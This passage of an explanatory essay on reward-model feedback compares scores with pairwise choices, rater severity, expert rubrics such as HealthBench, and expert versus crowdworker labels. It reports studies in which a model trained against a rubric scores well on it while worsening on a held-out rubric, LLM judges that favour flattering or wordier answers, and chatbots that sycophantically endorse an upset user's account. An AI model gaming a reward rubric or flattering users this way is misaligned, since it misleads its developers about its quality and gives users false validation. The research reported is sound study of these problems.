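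A strict rater might give every answer three points less than the lay rater above, scoring A at 3 and B at 1. Both raters prefer A. But if the dataset contains only the strict rater's 3 for A and the lay rater's 4 for B, the reward model learns to score B higher. Choices avoid this problem because a rater's strictness applies equally to both answers.

With enough overlap between raters, a developer can estimate strictness and remove it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this for hate speech with a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing. In its standard form, the model sets the log-odds of a rater giving point *k* on the scale rather than the point below it to

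$$\theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

where θ is how hateful the text is, δ how demanding the question is, α the rater's severity and τ with the subscript *k* the height of that particular step. In this setting a severe rater is one who needs more convincing before flagging a text. All the language models tested were less severe than the median human.

However, a single severity figure per rater may not be enough. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), LLM judges marked school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge's marks had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human marks, but the judges' average marks ranged from 30 points above the human level to 189 below it. The judges also compressed the scale, averaging 62 points too high on the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points too low on the strongest fifth.

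Scores also bunch near the top. About 80 percent of the answers in *Peering Through Preferences* scored above the midpoint of 4. The human raters often gave a perfect 7, while GPT-3.5 seldom did and mostly gave a 5 or 6. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found the same bunching among LLM judges using a ten-point scale. Answers that had won a comparison often got more than 8, but some judges gave the losers an average between 7 and 8. Adding points to the scale helps only if the judge uses them, and GPT-5 used about 20 of the 101 available in Landesberg's test.

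Finally, the points on a scale are in order but not necessarily evenly spaced. For a pharmacist, the step from 2 to 3 might separate a dangerous answer from a safe one, and the step from 6 to 7 a good answer from a slightly better phrased one. Squared error treats the two steps as equal. Ordinal regression instead learns where the boundaries lie. It gives each answer a hidden score *s* and sets the probability of a rating of *k* or lower to

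$$P(z \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s)$$

where the thresholds ζ can sit at any distance from one another. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, apply this to labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", with the gap between two answers' rewards in place of *s*. Earlier methods had set the spacing by hand. The developers of Llama 2, for example, tried required gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four strengths of preference.

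### The same answers, scored and compared

If scores and choices measured the same thing, a developer could collect whichever was cheaper and convert it to the other. Bansal, Dang and Grover tested whether they do in 2023. They had Alpaca-7B, a small model, write five answers to each of 5,200 instructions, then collected both scores and choices for the same answers. GPT-3.5 supplied most of these labels, enough for about 42,000 comparisons. The researchers also hired 26 crowdworkers to label 500 pairs. Thirteen scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen saw two answers together and chose one or called them equal. Four people labelled each item.

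The researchers then turned the scores into choices, so if A scored 5 and B scored 4, A won. The result differed from the direct choice in 59.4 percent of the human comparisons and 58 percent of GPT-3.5's (the paper's introduction swaps the two figures). Both percentages include cases where one method gave a tie and the other a winner, though the paper's tables allow a finer breakdown.

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5 |
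|---|---|---|
| Scores and choice favour the same answer | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both call the answers equal | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Scores are equal, choice favours one | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Choice is "equal", scores favour one | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Scores and choice favour opposite answers | 14.2% | 8.9% |

True reversals, where the two methods produced different winners, make up 14.2 percent of the human comparisons. That is about a quarter of the headline figure and about a third of the comparisons where both methods produced a winner.

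Some of that is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth person's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7 percent. The same rule applied to the table gives 63.1 percent, so the scores matched the choices about as well as one person's choice matched the majority of three others. Groups of three should agree better than that, because combining labels removes some noise, so the change of method probably did make a difference. But the difference was much smaller than the 59.4 percent figure suggests.

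Even one person's choices are not very stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons three days later and favoured the same answer 68 percent of the time. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample was only 75 comparisons.

Differences between people cannot explain GPT-3.5's results, since one model gave both kinds of label. The written explanations that Bansal and colleagues collected for some items suggest another cause. One task asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. People who scored the two answers separately checked each against the rules. They gave the first a 4 and the second a 2 because the second broke more rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of them liked that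 it turned the task into a riddle and found the first boring.

### Training on one method, testing with the other

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Judges then compared the selected answers, and a random Alpaca answer, with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

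When people judged by choosing, the random answers won 33.9 percent of the time, the score-trained model's picks 39.2 percent and the choice-trained model's picks 45.1 percent. Those are gains of 5.3 and 11.2 points over the base model. When people judged by scoring, the score-trained model gained 5 points and the choice-trained model about 4. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each method of judging favours the model trained on it.

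The evidence from human judges supports only half of that. The choice-trained model clearly did better under choices, but a difference of about one point under scores is well within the noise for 553 instructions. With GPT-3.5 as the judge and a different reward model, each model did better under the type of feedback it was trained on. The score-trained model won 47.7 to 42.0 under scoring and lost 43.9 to 47.3 under choosing. Converting the scores to pairs before training did not remove the pattern, so the type of loss was not the cause.

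Alpaca-7B was a weak model even in 2023, and its five answers to a prompt were often close in quality, which makes ties and reversals more likely. Later tests used stronger models, but with LLM judges instead of people. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared 1-to-5 scores with direct choices on 10,800 pairs. The two conflicted 23 percent of the time for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 28 percent for GPT-4o and 37 percent for a small Llama model, again counting ties. Much of the conflict came from the coarse scale. When the researchers used a 100-point scale and averaged the scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, the large Llama model's conflict rate fell to 15 percent.

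A tie is a fault only if the answers really differ. In Landesberg's matched test of 7,000 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied 59.8 percent of the time and its direct choices 3.9 percent. Where its scores tied but the reference scores did not, its choices were right 78.5 percent of the time, so the scores had missed real differences. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem with direct choices. Four LLM judges were told to assess only formatting in pairs of answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. They gave equal scores to 85 to 93 percent of these pairs but called a tie in at most 7 percent of direct comparisons. In another test, the researchers rewrote the losing answer of a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed about 35 percent of choices but only 9 percent of the preferences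 implied by scores. The scores may have changed less partly because they were less sensitive, since a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will also miss real improvements.

Some questions suit a score better than a choice. In a pilot for *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), people could say whether a reply was reasonable in its context, but struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable. The researchers therefore chose a yes-or-no rating.

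### Both labels from the same people

HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, allows a cleaner comparison. Its annotators saw a prompt with two answers, rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie, but they could mark both answers as invalid. Three to five people labelled most pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair, and excluded the pair from training if those three still conflicted or averaged out to no preference.

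In this dataset, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores correlated closely (0.90) with the direction and strength of the preference. Yet in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. Such pairs make up about 12 percent of the dataset.

The researchers tested their reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it ranks correctly, averaged over four categories.

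| Training data | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Choices, with strong preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, then ratings | 92.2 |
| Ratings, then choices derived from those ratings | 92.9 |
| Ratings, then the annotators' actual choices | 93.7 |

Models trained on ratings and models trained on choices performed nearly equally well, provided that the training on choices also used how strongly people preferred the response they chose. The best model was trained on ratings first and then on choices. Wang and colleagues think the reverse order failed because the model trained on choices gave scores from about −35 to 5, far outside the 0 to 4 range that the ratings required.

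Subtracting one rating from the other to get a choice did not improve the ratings model, which is unsurprising because the model had already learned from the same numbers. Subtraction also produces a tie when two answers have the same score, so it loses the preference in the 12 percent of pairs where people scored both answers equally but still preferred one. It also combines the errors in the two ratings. If those errors are independent and typically the same size, the error in the difference is about 1.4 times as large as the error in either rating.

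These differences are small. The gain from 93.0 to 93.7 is not much more than the sampling error of a test this size, and the researchers used RewardBench itself to decide which saved version of each model to report. A larger gap appeared when they trained a chatbot directly with DPO. On AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two benchmarks where an LLM judge compares answers in pairs, the chatbot trained on real choices scored 40.4 and 52.8, while the one trained on choices derived from ratings scored 32.6 and 47.7. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores each answer alone, the scores were almost the same, 8.66 and 8.61 out of 10. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with human judges. Training on choices had a clear advantage when the judges also made choices, and little or none when they gave scores.

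### Why the two studies differ

The 59 percent disagreement and the 0.90 correlation don't necessarily conflict, because they come from very different procedures. Bansal and colleagues had one group of people score and another choose. They allowed ties and counted every mismatch, and their guidelines left room for subjective judgment. Nvidia's annotators each gave scores and then chose immediately afterward, so they could match their choice to the scores they had just given. They also had a ranked list of priorities, with following instructions first and correctness second.

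How many answers annotators see at once may matter as much. Nvidia's annotators always saw both answers, even when giving scores. In an extra test, Bansal and colleagues had people score two answers shown together. Those scores disagreed with the scores given to single answers 58 percent of the time, about as often as choices did. Much of the conflict may therefore come from seeing one answer or two, rather than from giving a number or picking a winner.

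Psychologists have known of such effects for decades. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize, and separately to put a price on each. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Random error cannot account for these preference reversals, because they occurred within the same person and mostly ran in one direction. Bansal and colleagues could not test whether individual people reversed their preferences, because different people did the scoring and the choosing. A closer parallel is Tripathi and colleagues' finding that LLM judges gave extra weight to style in direct comparisons.

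Christopher Hsee found in 1996 that seeing options together also changes which features count. People shown only one of two second-hand music dictionaries offered more for the one in perfect condition, but people shown both offered more for the one with a torn cover, because the comparison showed them that its 20,000 entries were a lot. The painkiller answers could have a similar effect. A lay rater who sees only answer A has no reason to doubt the dose and may well give it a 6. If the rater also sees answer B, they can tell that the two maximums differ and that at least one must be wrong, though not which one.

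## What an expert assessment records

Unlike a lay rater, a pharmacist who sees both painkiller answers can tell which daily maximum is wrong. Her report that answer A doubles the safe dose is an expert assessment because it rests on a standard that doesn't depend on her taste. Her label should be the same even if she finds A charming and B rude. If a change in her taste would change the label, it is an expert preference.

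Experts give expert assessments only if the questions ask for them. For *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to real patients' questions. Doctors had written a third of the answers, and two language models had written the rest. The physicians recorded whether each answer agreed with current medical knowledge, addressed the patient's question and communicated risks, rather than whether they liked it. Another physician could check these judgments against medical knowledge and the text of the question and answer.

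### Fact, practice and taste

A drug's maximum daily dose is a question of fact, so a layperson who looked it up with enough care would get the same figure as the pharmacist. Her training helps her check it faster, know which reference to trust, and notice a wrong figure when nobody has suggested there is a problem.

Professional practice is harder to look up. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 65-kilogram man whose blood has become dangerously acidic. A formula multiplies his base deficit of 40, a measure of the imbalance, by his weight and by 0.3. This gives 780 milliequivalents, which anyone can check with a calculator. The reference answer is only about 150, because correcting the imbalance too quickly is risky. That lower figure comes from a view of what a competent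 clinician would do.

On questions like this, experts help set the standard they apply, so it can change and differ from place to place. *ClinConsensus* (2026) is a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) made for Chinese clinical practice, partly because the best-known medical benchmark did not cover Chinese guidelines. Experts can also disagree about what good practice requires.

The pharmacist has no special authority on matters of taste. She may know from experience that patients ignore advice in a tone as curt as B's, but that is a testable claim about patients. Judging writing involves both professional practice and taste. An editor who calls an introduction bloated is applying a standard that other editors share and also reporting that the introduction bored her, and she may not be able to separate the two.

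An expert may need to judge several qualities of the same answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tested AI-written second opinions on difficult medical cases and marked eight qualities separately, including use of the facts, coherence of reasoning, treatment plan and safety. Separate marks are useful because a report can name the right disease and still recommend the wrong treatment.

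### Verdicts, corrections and marked steps

The simplest expert assessment is a verdict on whether an answer is correct. Unlike choosing between answers, this doesn't require a second answer for comparison, but the verdict alone doesn't show where the error is.

A correction does show this. But if the pharmacist fixes the dose in answer A and also tones down a sentence she finds gushing, her edit mixes an assessment with a preference, and the text doesn't show which change is which.

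An expert can mark each step of an answer, a method researchers call process supervision, to show where the fault is without rewriting the answer. If a model answers the bicarbonate question by recommending all 780 within four hours, an expert can mark the arithmetic correct and only the recommendation wrong. Gunjal and colleagues say step labels give denser guidance but have a high annotation cost.

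Bologna and colleagues had physicians judge some answers whole and others one sentence at a time, up to six sentences per answer. Judging by sentence took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the answer whole. Agreement between physicians about correctness was higher when they judged by sentence, rising from 0.74 to about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Agreement about relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer.

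A developer also needs a rule for combining the marks. If five of six sentences are correct and the sixth doubles the dose, an average gives 0.83. One of the rules that Bologna and colleagues used gives zero, because any incorrect sentence makes the whole answer incorrect. They also found that marking three sentences instead of six gave similar ratings with about half the effort. Marking three is sensible for comparing models on average, but a random three out of six will miss a single dangerous sentence half the time.

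### HealthBench

The largest well-documented set of expert rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes it, HealthBench has 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional, most of them generated by a language model. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and the median rubric has 11 criteria. In total, 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 different criteria.

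Completeness accounts for 39 percent of the criteria, accuracy 33 percent, awareness of context 16 percent, quality of communication 8 percent and following instructions 4 percent. A lay rater might choose between the two painkiller answers based entirely on quality of communication, which makes up 8 percent of the criteria here.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the rules that fourteen clinicians from Chinese hospitals followed when developing criteria for assessing answers. Each criterion had to cover one thing an answer should or should not do, and no medical claim could count twice. Some of the clinicians wrote criteria, others checked the evidence behind them, and two independent reviewers settled disputes.

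HealthBench gives every criterion a number of points, which is negative for things an answer should avoid. The score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points of all criteria met, positive and negative}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}$$

An invented four-line rubric for the painkiller question shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct daily maximum | +6 | 0 | 6 |
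| Gives the minimum interval between doses | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges the user's pain | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| States a maximum above the safe limit | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 10** | | **−7** | **6** |
| **Score** | | **−0.7** | **0.6** |

Answer B easily beats A, but it scores only 0.6 because it omits the interval and ignores the user's pain. Without the negative line, A would score 0.1, the same as a sympathetic answer that gave no dose. The last line overlaps with the first, since any answer that meets the last must fail the first. Under the Chinese clinicians' rules, the pharmacist would probably have had to merge them.

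An answer with a serious fault can still get a respectable score. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the benchmark with software from the UK government, gives an example about a woman with diabetes who is afraid to start insulin. An answer earns 22 points if it has all four good qualities and loses 8 if it invents clinical information. An answer that does both would therefore score 14/22, or 0.64.

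Some designers think that is too lenient. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well models summarize medical evidence, deducts 6 points for one invented citation and awards 5 for correctly stating both the direction and the size of an effect. PhysicianBench, one of the tests used in *InclusionMed* (2026), prevents trade-offs altogether by counting a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint.

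### Checking the automatic marker

Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, but a language model applies them, checking the answer against one criterion at a time in the context of the conversation. A HealthBench score is therefore an expert assessment only to the extent that the model's judgments match a physician's.

To test this, OpenAI compared the marker with physicians on 60,896 examples, each with a fixed answer, a criterion and the verdict of a majority of physicians. OpenAI used macro F1, which scores the marker separately on "met" and "not met" and averages the two. The score for each verdict combines how often the marker is right when it gives that verdict with the share of true cases it finds. Simple accuracy would be misleading because, if answers met 80 percent of the criteria, a marker that always gave "met" would be right 80 percent of the time. Its macro F1 would be about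 0.44, the average of 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

GPT-4.1, which OpenAI chose as the marker, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can stand in for a typical physician in applying criteria that physicians have already written, but it doesn't show that those criteria are right.

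The result may not hold for other markers or other tasks. Inspect Evals tried three cheaper models on the same check and found no significant difference between them. But when one of the three marked a sample of 250 conversations, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.51, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's own results. Different settings may explain part of that gap, but ranking models using scores from different markers would be unwise. RAND tested automatic rubric markers on open-ended tasks and found average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points. Its best marker did about as well as a small group of nonexperts, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

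EvidenceAgentBench includes a simple test for whether a marker is giving credit based on the rubric alone. The test sends the marker every criterion with an empty answer, and every verdict must be "not met".

### HealthBench Professional and the physicians' own scores

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, has 525 cases covering questions that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional* lists three uses: consultation about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and three or more physicians wrote and repeatedly adjudicated each rubric over three phases. Adjudication makes the rubric less dependent on one author's habits, but it doesn't guarantee that the rubric is correct.

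An outside check suggests that most of the criteria rest on a standard beyond the physicians' own preferences. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports a comparison of 1,135 criteria with medical guidelines, using a language model and some manual checking. Of these, 150 dealt with non-clinical matters such as formatting. Guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985, or 89 percent, and contradicted 28. For most of the rest, the relevant guideline did not address the point. A criterion that no guideline supports may still be sound, since guidelines leave out much of good practice, but the only evidence for it is the physicians' agreement.

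On the original HealthBench, physicians who wrote answers without AI scored 0.13. Those given answers from September 2024 models to work from scored 0.31, and those given answers from April 2025 models scored 0.48, while the April 2025 models alone scored 0.49. Physicians improved the older models' answers, but their changes to the April 2025 answers produced no overall gain that the rubrics measured.

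Models may have given better answers, but a rubric with 39 percent of its criteria on completeness also favours long answers, and physicians write short ones. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' reference answers averaged 94 words, while models typically wrote 200 to 500. Two correct sentences from a doctor may serve a patient well but still miss most of the criteria on a long checklist.

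HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians still scored above physicians who had unlimited time and web access, so answer length and physicians' haste can't fully explain its higher score. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says the company now uses both benchmarks to compare versions of ChatGPT.

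### From rubrics to rewards

Experts cannot mark answers as fast as reinforcement learning produces them. The medical dataset that Gunjal and colleagues built has about 20,000 prompts, and their model wrote 16 answers to each prompt it trained on, so one pass through the data would produce about 320,000 answers. At 239 seconds each, the faster pace in the study by Bologna and colleagues, a physician would need about 21,000 hours to mark them, or more than ten years of full-time work. A rubric is written only once per prompt and can be used to mark all 16 answers.

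Gunjal and colleagues turn a rubric into a reward signal with nearly the same formula as HealthBench:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w* with the subscript *j* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c* is 1 if answer *y* to prompt *x* meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns points for avoiding the pitfall. A language model marks the 16 answers. If the rubric's only criterion is "gives the correct result", the formula reduces to the direct reward for correct answers that developers use in mathematics and programming.

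In another version, the marker reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10 instead of a sum. This worked best overall. Compared with training on a 1-to-10 rating without a rubric, it raised HealthBench scores by up to 31 percent in relative terms. The gain was 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. That gain is smaller but more reassuring, because the questions have right answers and no scoring rubric that the training rubrics could resemble.

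In a further experiment, they trained a small model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings from an LLM judge, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings from an LLM judge that saw a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
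| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Imitation did worst, which fits the low scores of physicians' own answers. The difference between the last two rows is probably too small to matter. If the two methods do work about equally well, an expert can contribute by writing or approving one good answer, and a model can turn that answer into criteria. Models seem to be worse at predicting mistakes, since removing the pitfalls from model-written rubrics left the score unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that anticipating a dangerous error takes human expertise.

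A rubric is easier to inspect and change than a reward model. If a chatbot gives unsafe intervals between doses, a developer can add a line about intervals to the rubric but can't find a corresponding line in a reward model. But OpenAI's alignment researchers point out that developers check rubrics against only a small set of human preferences, while reward models learn from a very large one.

### What the criteria leave out

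Experts can often recognize good work without being able to list in advance what makes it good. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write follow-ups to published research, includes a study to test how much this matters. Scientists read three anonymous AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and say whether each comes near the original's quality or impact. The researchers compare those judgments with scores from rubrics written before the scientists read any of the AI papers.

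Researchers at Meta found a large gap of this kind in academic writing (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*). They removed one section, such as the introduction, from a good computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Two leading models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then compared the two versions, seeing each pair in both orders. They chose the AI's version 63.5 to 84.6 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote rubrics for the task, the AI's version scored higher every time.

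The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. Models scored well by condensing the whole paper into each section, while human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. An answer can meet every item in a rubric like this and still be tiresome to read.

This is a failure of the judges only if the published section is better than its replacement. Li and colleagues assumed it was, but no human experts compared the two.

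Expert-aligned rubrics, the proposed remedy, build in the same assumption. A model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the human sections outscore the AI ones. On five papers held back for testing, the human sections went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 ahead. The new criteria favoured selectivity, concision and keeping to the section's purpose. The human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers but only 0.37 for badly written ones, which is evidence that the procedure didn't merely learn to detect human authorship.

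The team then used these rubrics as the reward to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. On a scale where the human sections score 10, its score rose from 8.1 to 9.6 on the least favourable of three rubrics. The researchers also compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for the researchers' own papers, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's sections 16 to 2. A similar comparison of story continuations favoured the trained model 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgments were the human evidence when Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had solved the problem of "AI slop", meaning fluent but poor machine writing.

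The judgments suggest that training improved the model, but all of them came from the research team, and none compared the model with a human writer. The 18 judgments about papers are also expert preferences, because the researchers picked the section they thought was better instead of scoring each one against a standard.

Training against a rubric can also make a model worse in ways the rubric does not measure. After the first round, Meta's model scored 11.0 on the rubric used in training, higher than the human sections. On a second rubric, not used in training, it scored 7.0, down from 10.4 before training. In the story task, the trained model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the human stories. When the team added a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation, the average dropped to about 20. The rubric score was 8.2 both with and without the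 program, so it did not reflect the change. Scale Labs, presenting the paper *Chasing the Tail*, attributes such failures to rewards that cannot distinguish excellent answers from great ones.

A good rubric also needs a capable marker. Even with Meta's improved rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B scored AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones, while stronger markers scored the human writing higher. Training on Wikipedia sections raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0 out of 10, and Li and colleagues think the marker used in training may have been too weak.

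All of this makes it risky to collect expert judgments once and then train against them indefinitely. Ye and Benton (2026) propose a training cycle for subjects where experts can judge only a few outputs, and tested it on creative writing. They build a stand-in reward from experts' written comments and train on it until higher scores no longer mean better outputs. Then they collect comments on the new outputs and update the reward before training again.

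## Where experts and other people reach different verdicts

An expert's label costs many times as much as a crowdworker's, so a developer needs to know how often the two would differ. To measure this, both groups must judge the same answers, and the dataset must keep each person's label. Few datasets meet both conditions, but MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, does. It contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale.

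### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref to compare the verdicts of two pools, crowdworkers and experts, with two people from each pool judging each comparison. The results depended heavily on the rule for deciding a pool's verdict when its two members disagreed. Across all the comparisons, the pools chose opposite winners 2.5 percent of the time if every split counted as a tie, and 29.8 percent of the time under a rule that favoured answer A. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The pools gave different verdicts on 23.6 percent of these, counting a tie against a winner as a difference, and chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

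Chance alone could produce a figure as large as the 9.2 percent, so it can't be treated as the value of expertise. If both pools contained the same kind of people, each picking the stronger answer 82 percent of the time and never calling a tie, two people from the same pool would sometimes both pick the weaker answer by chance. The pools would then name opposite winners on about 9 percent of the comparisons where both were unanimous. A comparison between two pairs of crowdworkers is needed as a control, but it is missing.

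Jha's second dataset supports the same point. In MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the benchmark's creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same answers. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. These two skilled groups conflicted about as often as experts and crowdworkers did.

The MultiPref experts were also annotators who had passed a screening for subject knowledge, not practising professionals judging cases from their own work. The two experts who rated each item disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. Screening can also fail badly at identifying experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text meant one person or several. Crowdworkers who claimed expertise in the English language got 68.5 percent right, other crowdworkers got 69.0 percent, and local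 students got 80.8 percent. The crowdworkers had probably not understood that "expertise" meant training in linguistics.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

Jha also ranked the six models twice, once by the experts' verdicts and once by the crowdworkers'. The two rankings were identical.

A ranking uses each model's win rate, which averages over thousands of comparisons, so reversed verdicts can largely cancel out. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons and experts reverse the crowdworkers' verdict on 92. If 50 reversals help the model and 42 hurt it, its win rate rises by only 0.8 points. In MultiPref, switching between crowdworkers and experts changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

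A reward model trains on the individual pairs, so each of those 92 labels affects its scores. Random reversals would do limited damage, as Shen and colleagues found. But if crowdworkers keep choosing kind answers with wrong doses, the reward model will learn to score such answers highly, even if the errors cancel out in a ranking. Jha suspects that the choice of pool affects reward models but did not train one, so nobody knows how much harm the reversals in MultiPref would do.

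The ranking was also lucky to survive. Two neighbouring models trade places when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between their win rates. Jha put the typical size (the standard deviation) of that difference at 2.6 points. One pair of neighbours in MultiPref was only 0.8 points apart, which gave it a 38 percent chance of swapping. A longer ranking squeezes more models into the same range, so the gaps shrink while the number of pairs that could swap grows. If *q* is the chance that one pair of neighbours swaps and *K* the number of models, the chance of at least one swap is roughly

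$$1 - (1 - q)^{K-1}$$

The table applies this to models spread evenly over the range of win rates in MultiPref.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | over 99.9% |

Jha recalculated the six-model ranking from many random samples of the comparisons, and the order changed in 28 percent of them, which matches the first row. The other rows are extrapolations from only six models. Still, public rankings often list dozens of models, many of them closer together than these six, and their order probably depends in part on who judged them.

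### Which side LLM judges take

Jha found that LLM judges agreed more often with crowdworkers than with experts, which suggests that the two groups are not interchangeable. Three open models each judged 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with every pair shown in both orders. On the comparisons where a model gave the same verdict both times, its agreement with crowdworkers was higher by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 points. Across all comparisons, the gaps were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three could be due to chance.

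Jha first suspected that the experts' labels were noisier, which would lower any judge's agreement with them. If so, the most consistent judge should have shown the largest gap, but it showed the smallest, so he withdrew that explanation. He now wonders whether the judges picked up the crowd's preferences from training data labelled by crowdworkers, but he had no records of that data to check.

Other choices affected the judges more than the pool did. When Jha changed only the format of one judge's verdicts, the judge gave the same verdict as before on just 47.2 percent of items.

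An earlier study found a wider gap between GPT-4's agreement with lay people and its agreement with experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of answers to questions in their fields. Ten lay users for each field and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the lay users 80 percent of the time, with the dietitians 64 percent and with the psychologists 60 percent. The experts agreed among themselves 75 percent of the time in dietetics and 72 percent in psychology. Each field had only 25 questions, so the gap amounts to four or five questions. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 points, or one question.

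LLM judges sometimes disagree with crowdworkers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person supports another. They all answered specific questions, such as how far the supporter gave unsolicited advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, typical agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.60 between the experts and a language model. The crowdworkers were less reliable than the models.

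The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Jha's judges and GPT-4 mainly had to say which answer was better, which left the meaning of "better" open. The models in the study by Kumar and colleagues were given a definition of each quality and some worked examples. The studies also covered different subjects and used different models, so this explanation needs a direct test. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants an LLM judge to follow experts should give it the experts' criteria as well as their job title.

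### Emotional support

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots that endorse an upset person's version of events, a behaviour that lay raters find hard to notice. A chatbot can comfort someone without taking a position on what happened. If it says of an absent friend, "They clearly don't respect you," it is claiming something it has no way of knowing. Such agreement is close to sycophancy, but it often comes in a calm and caring tone.

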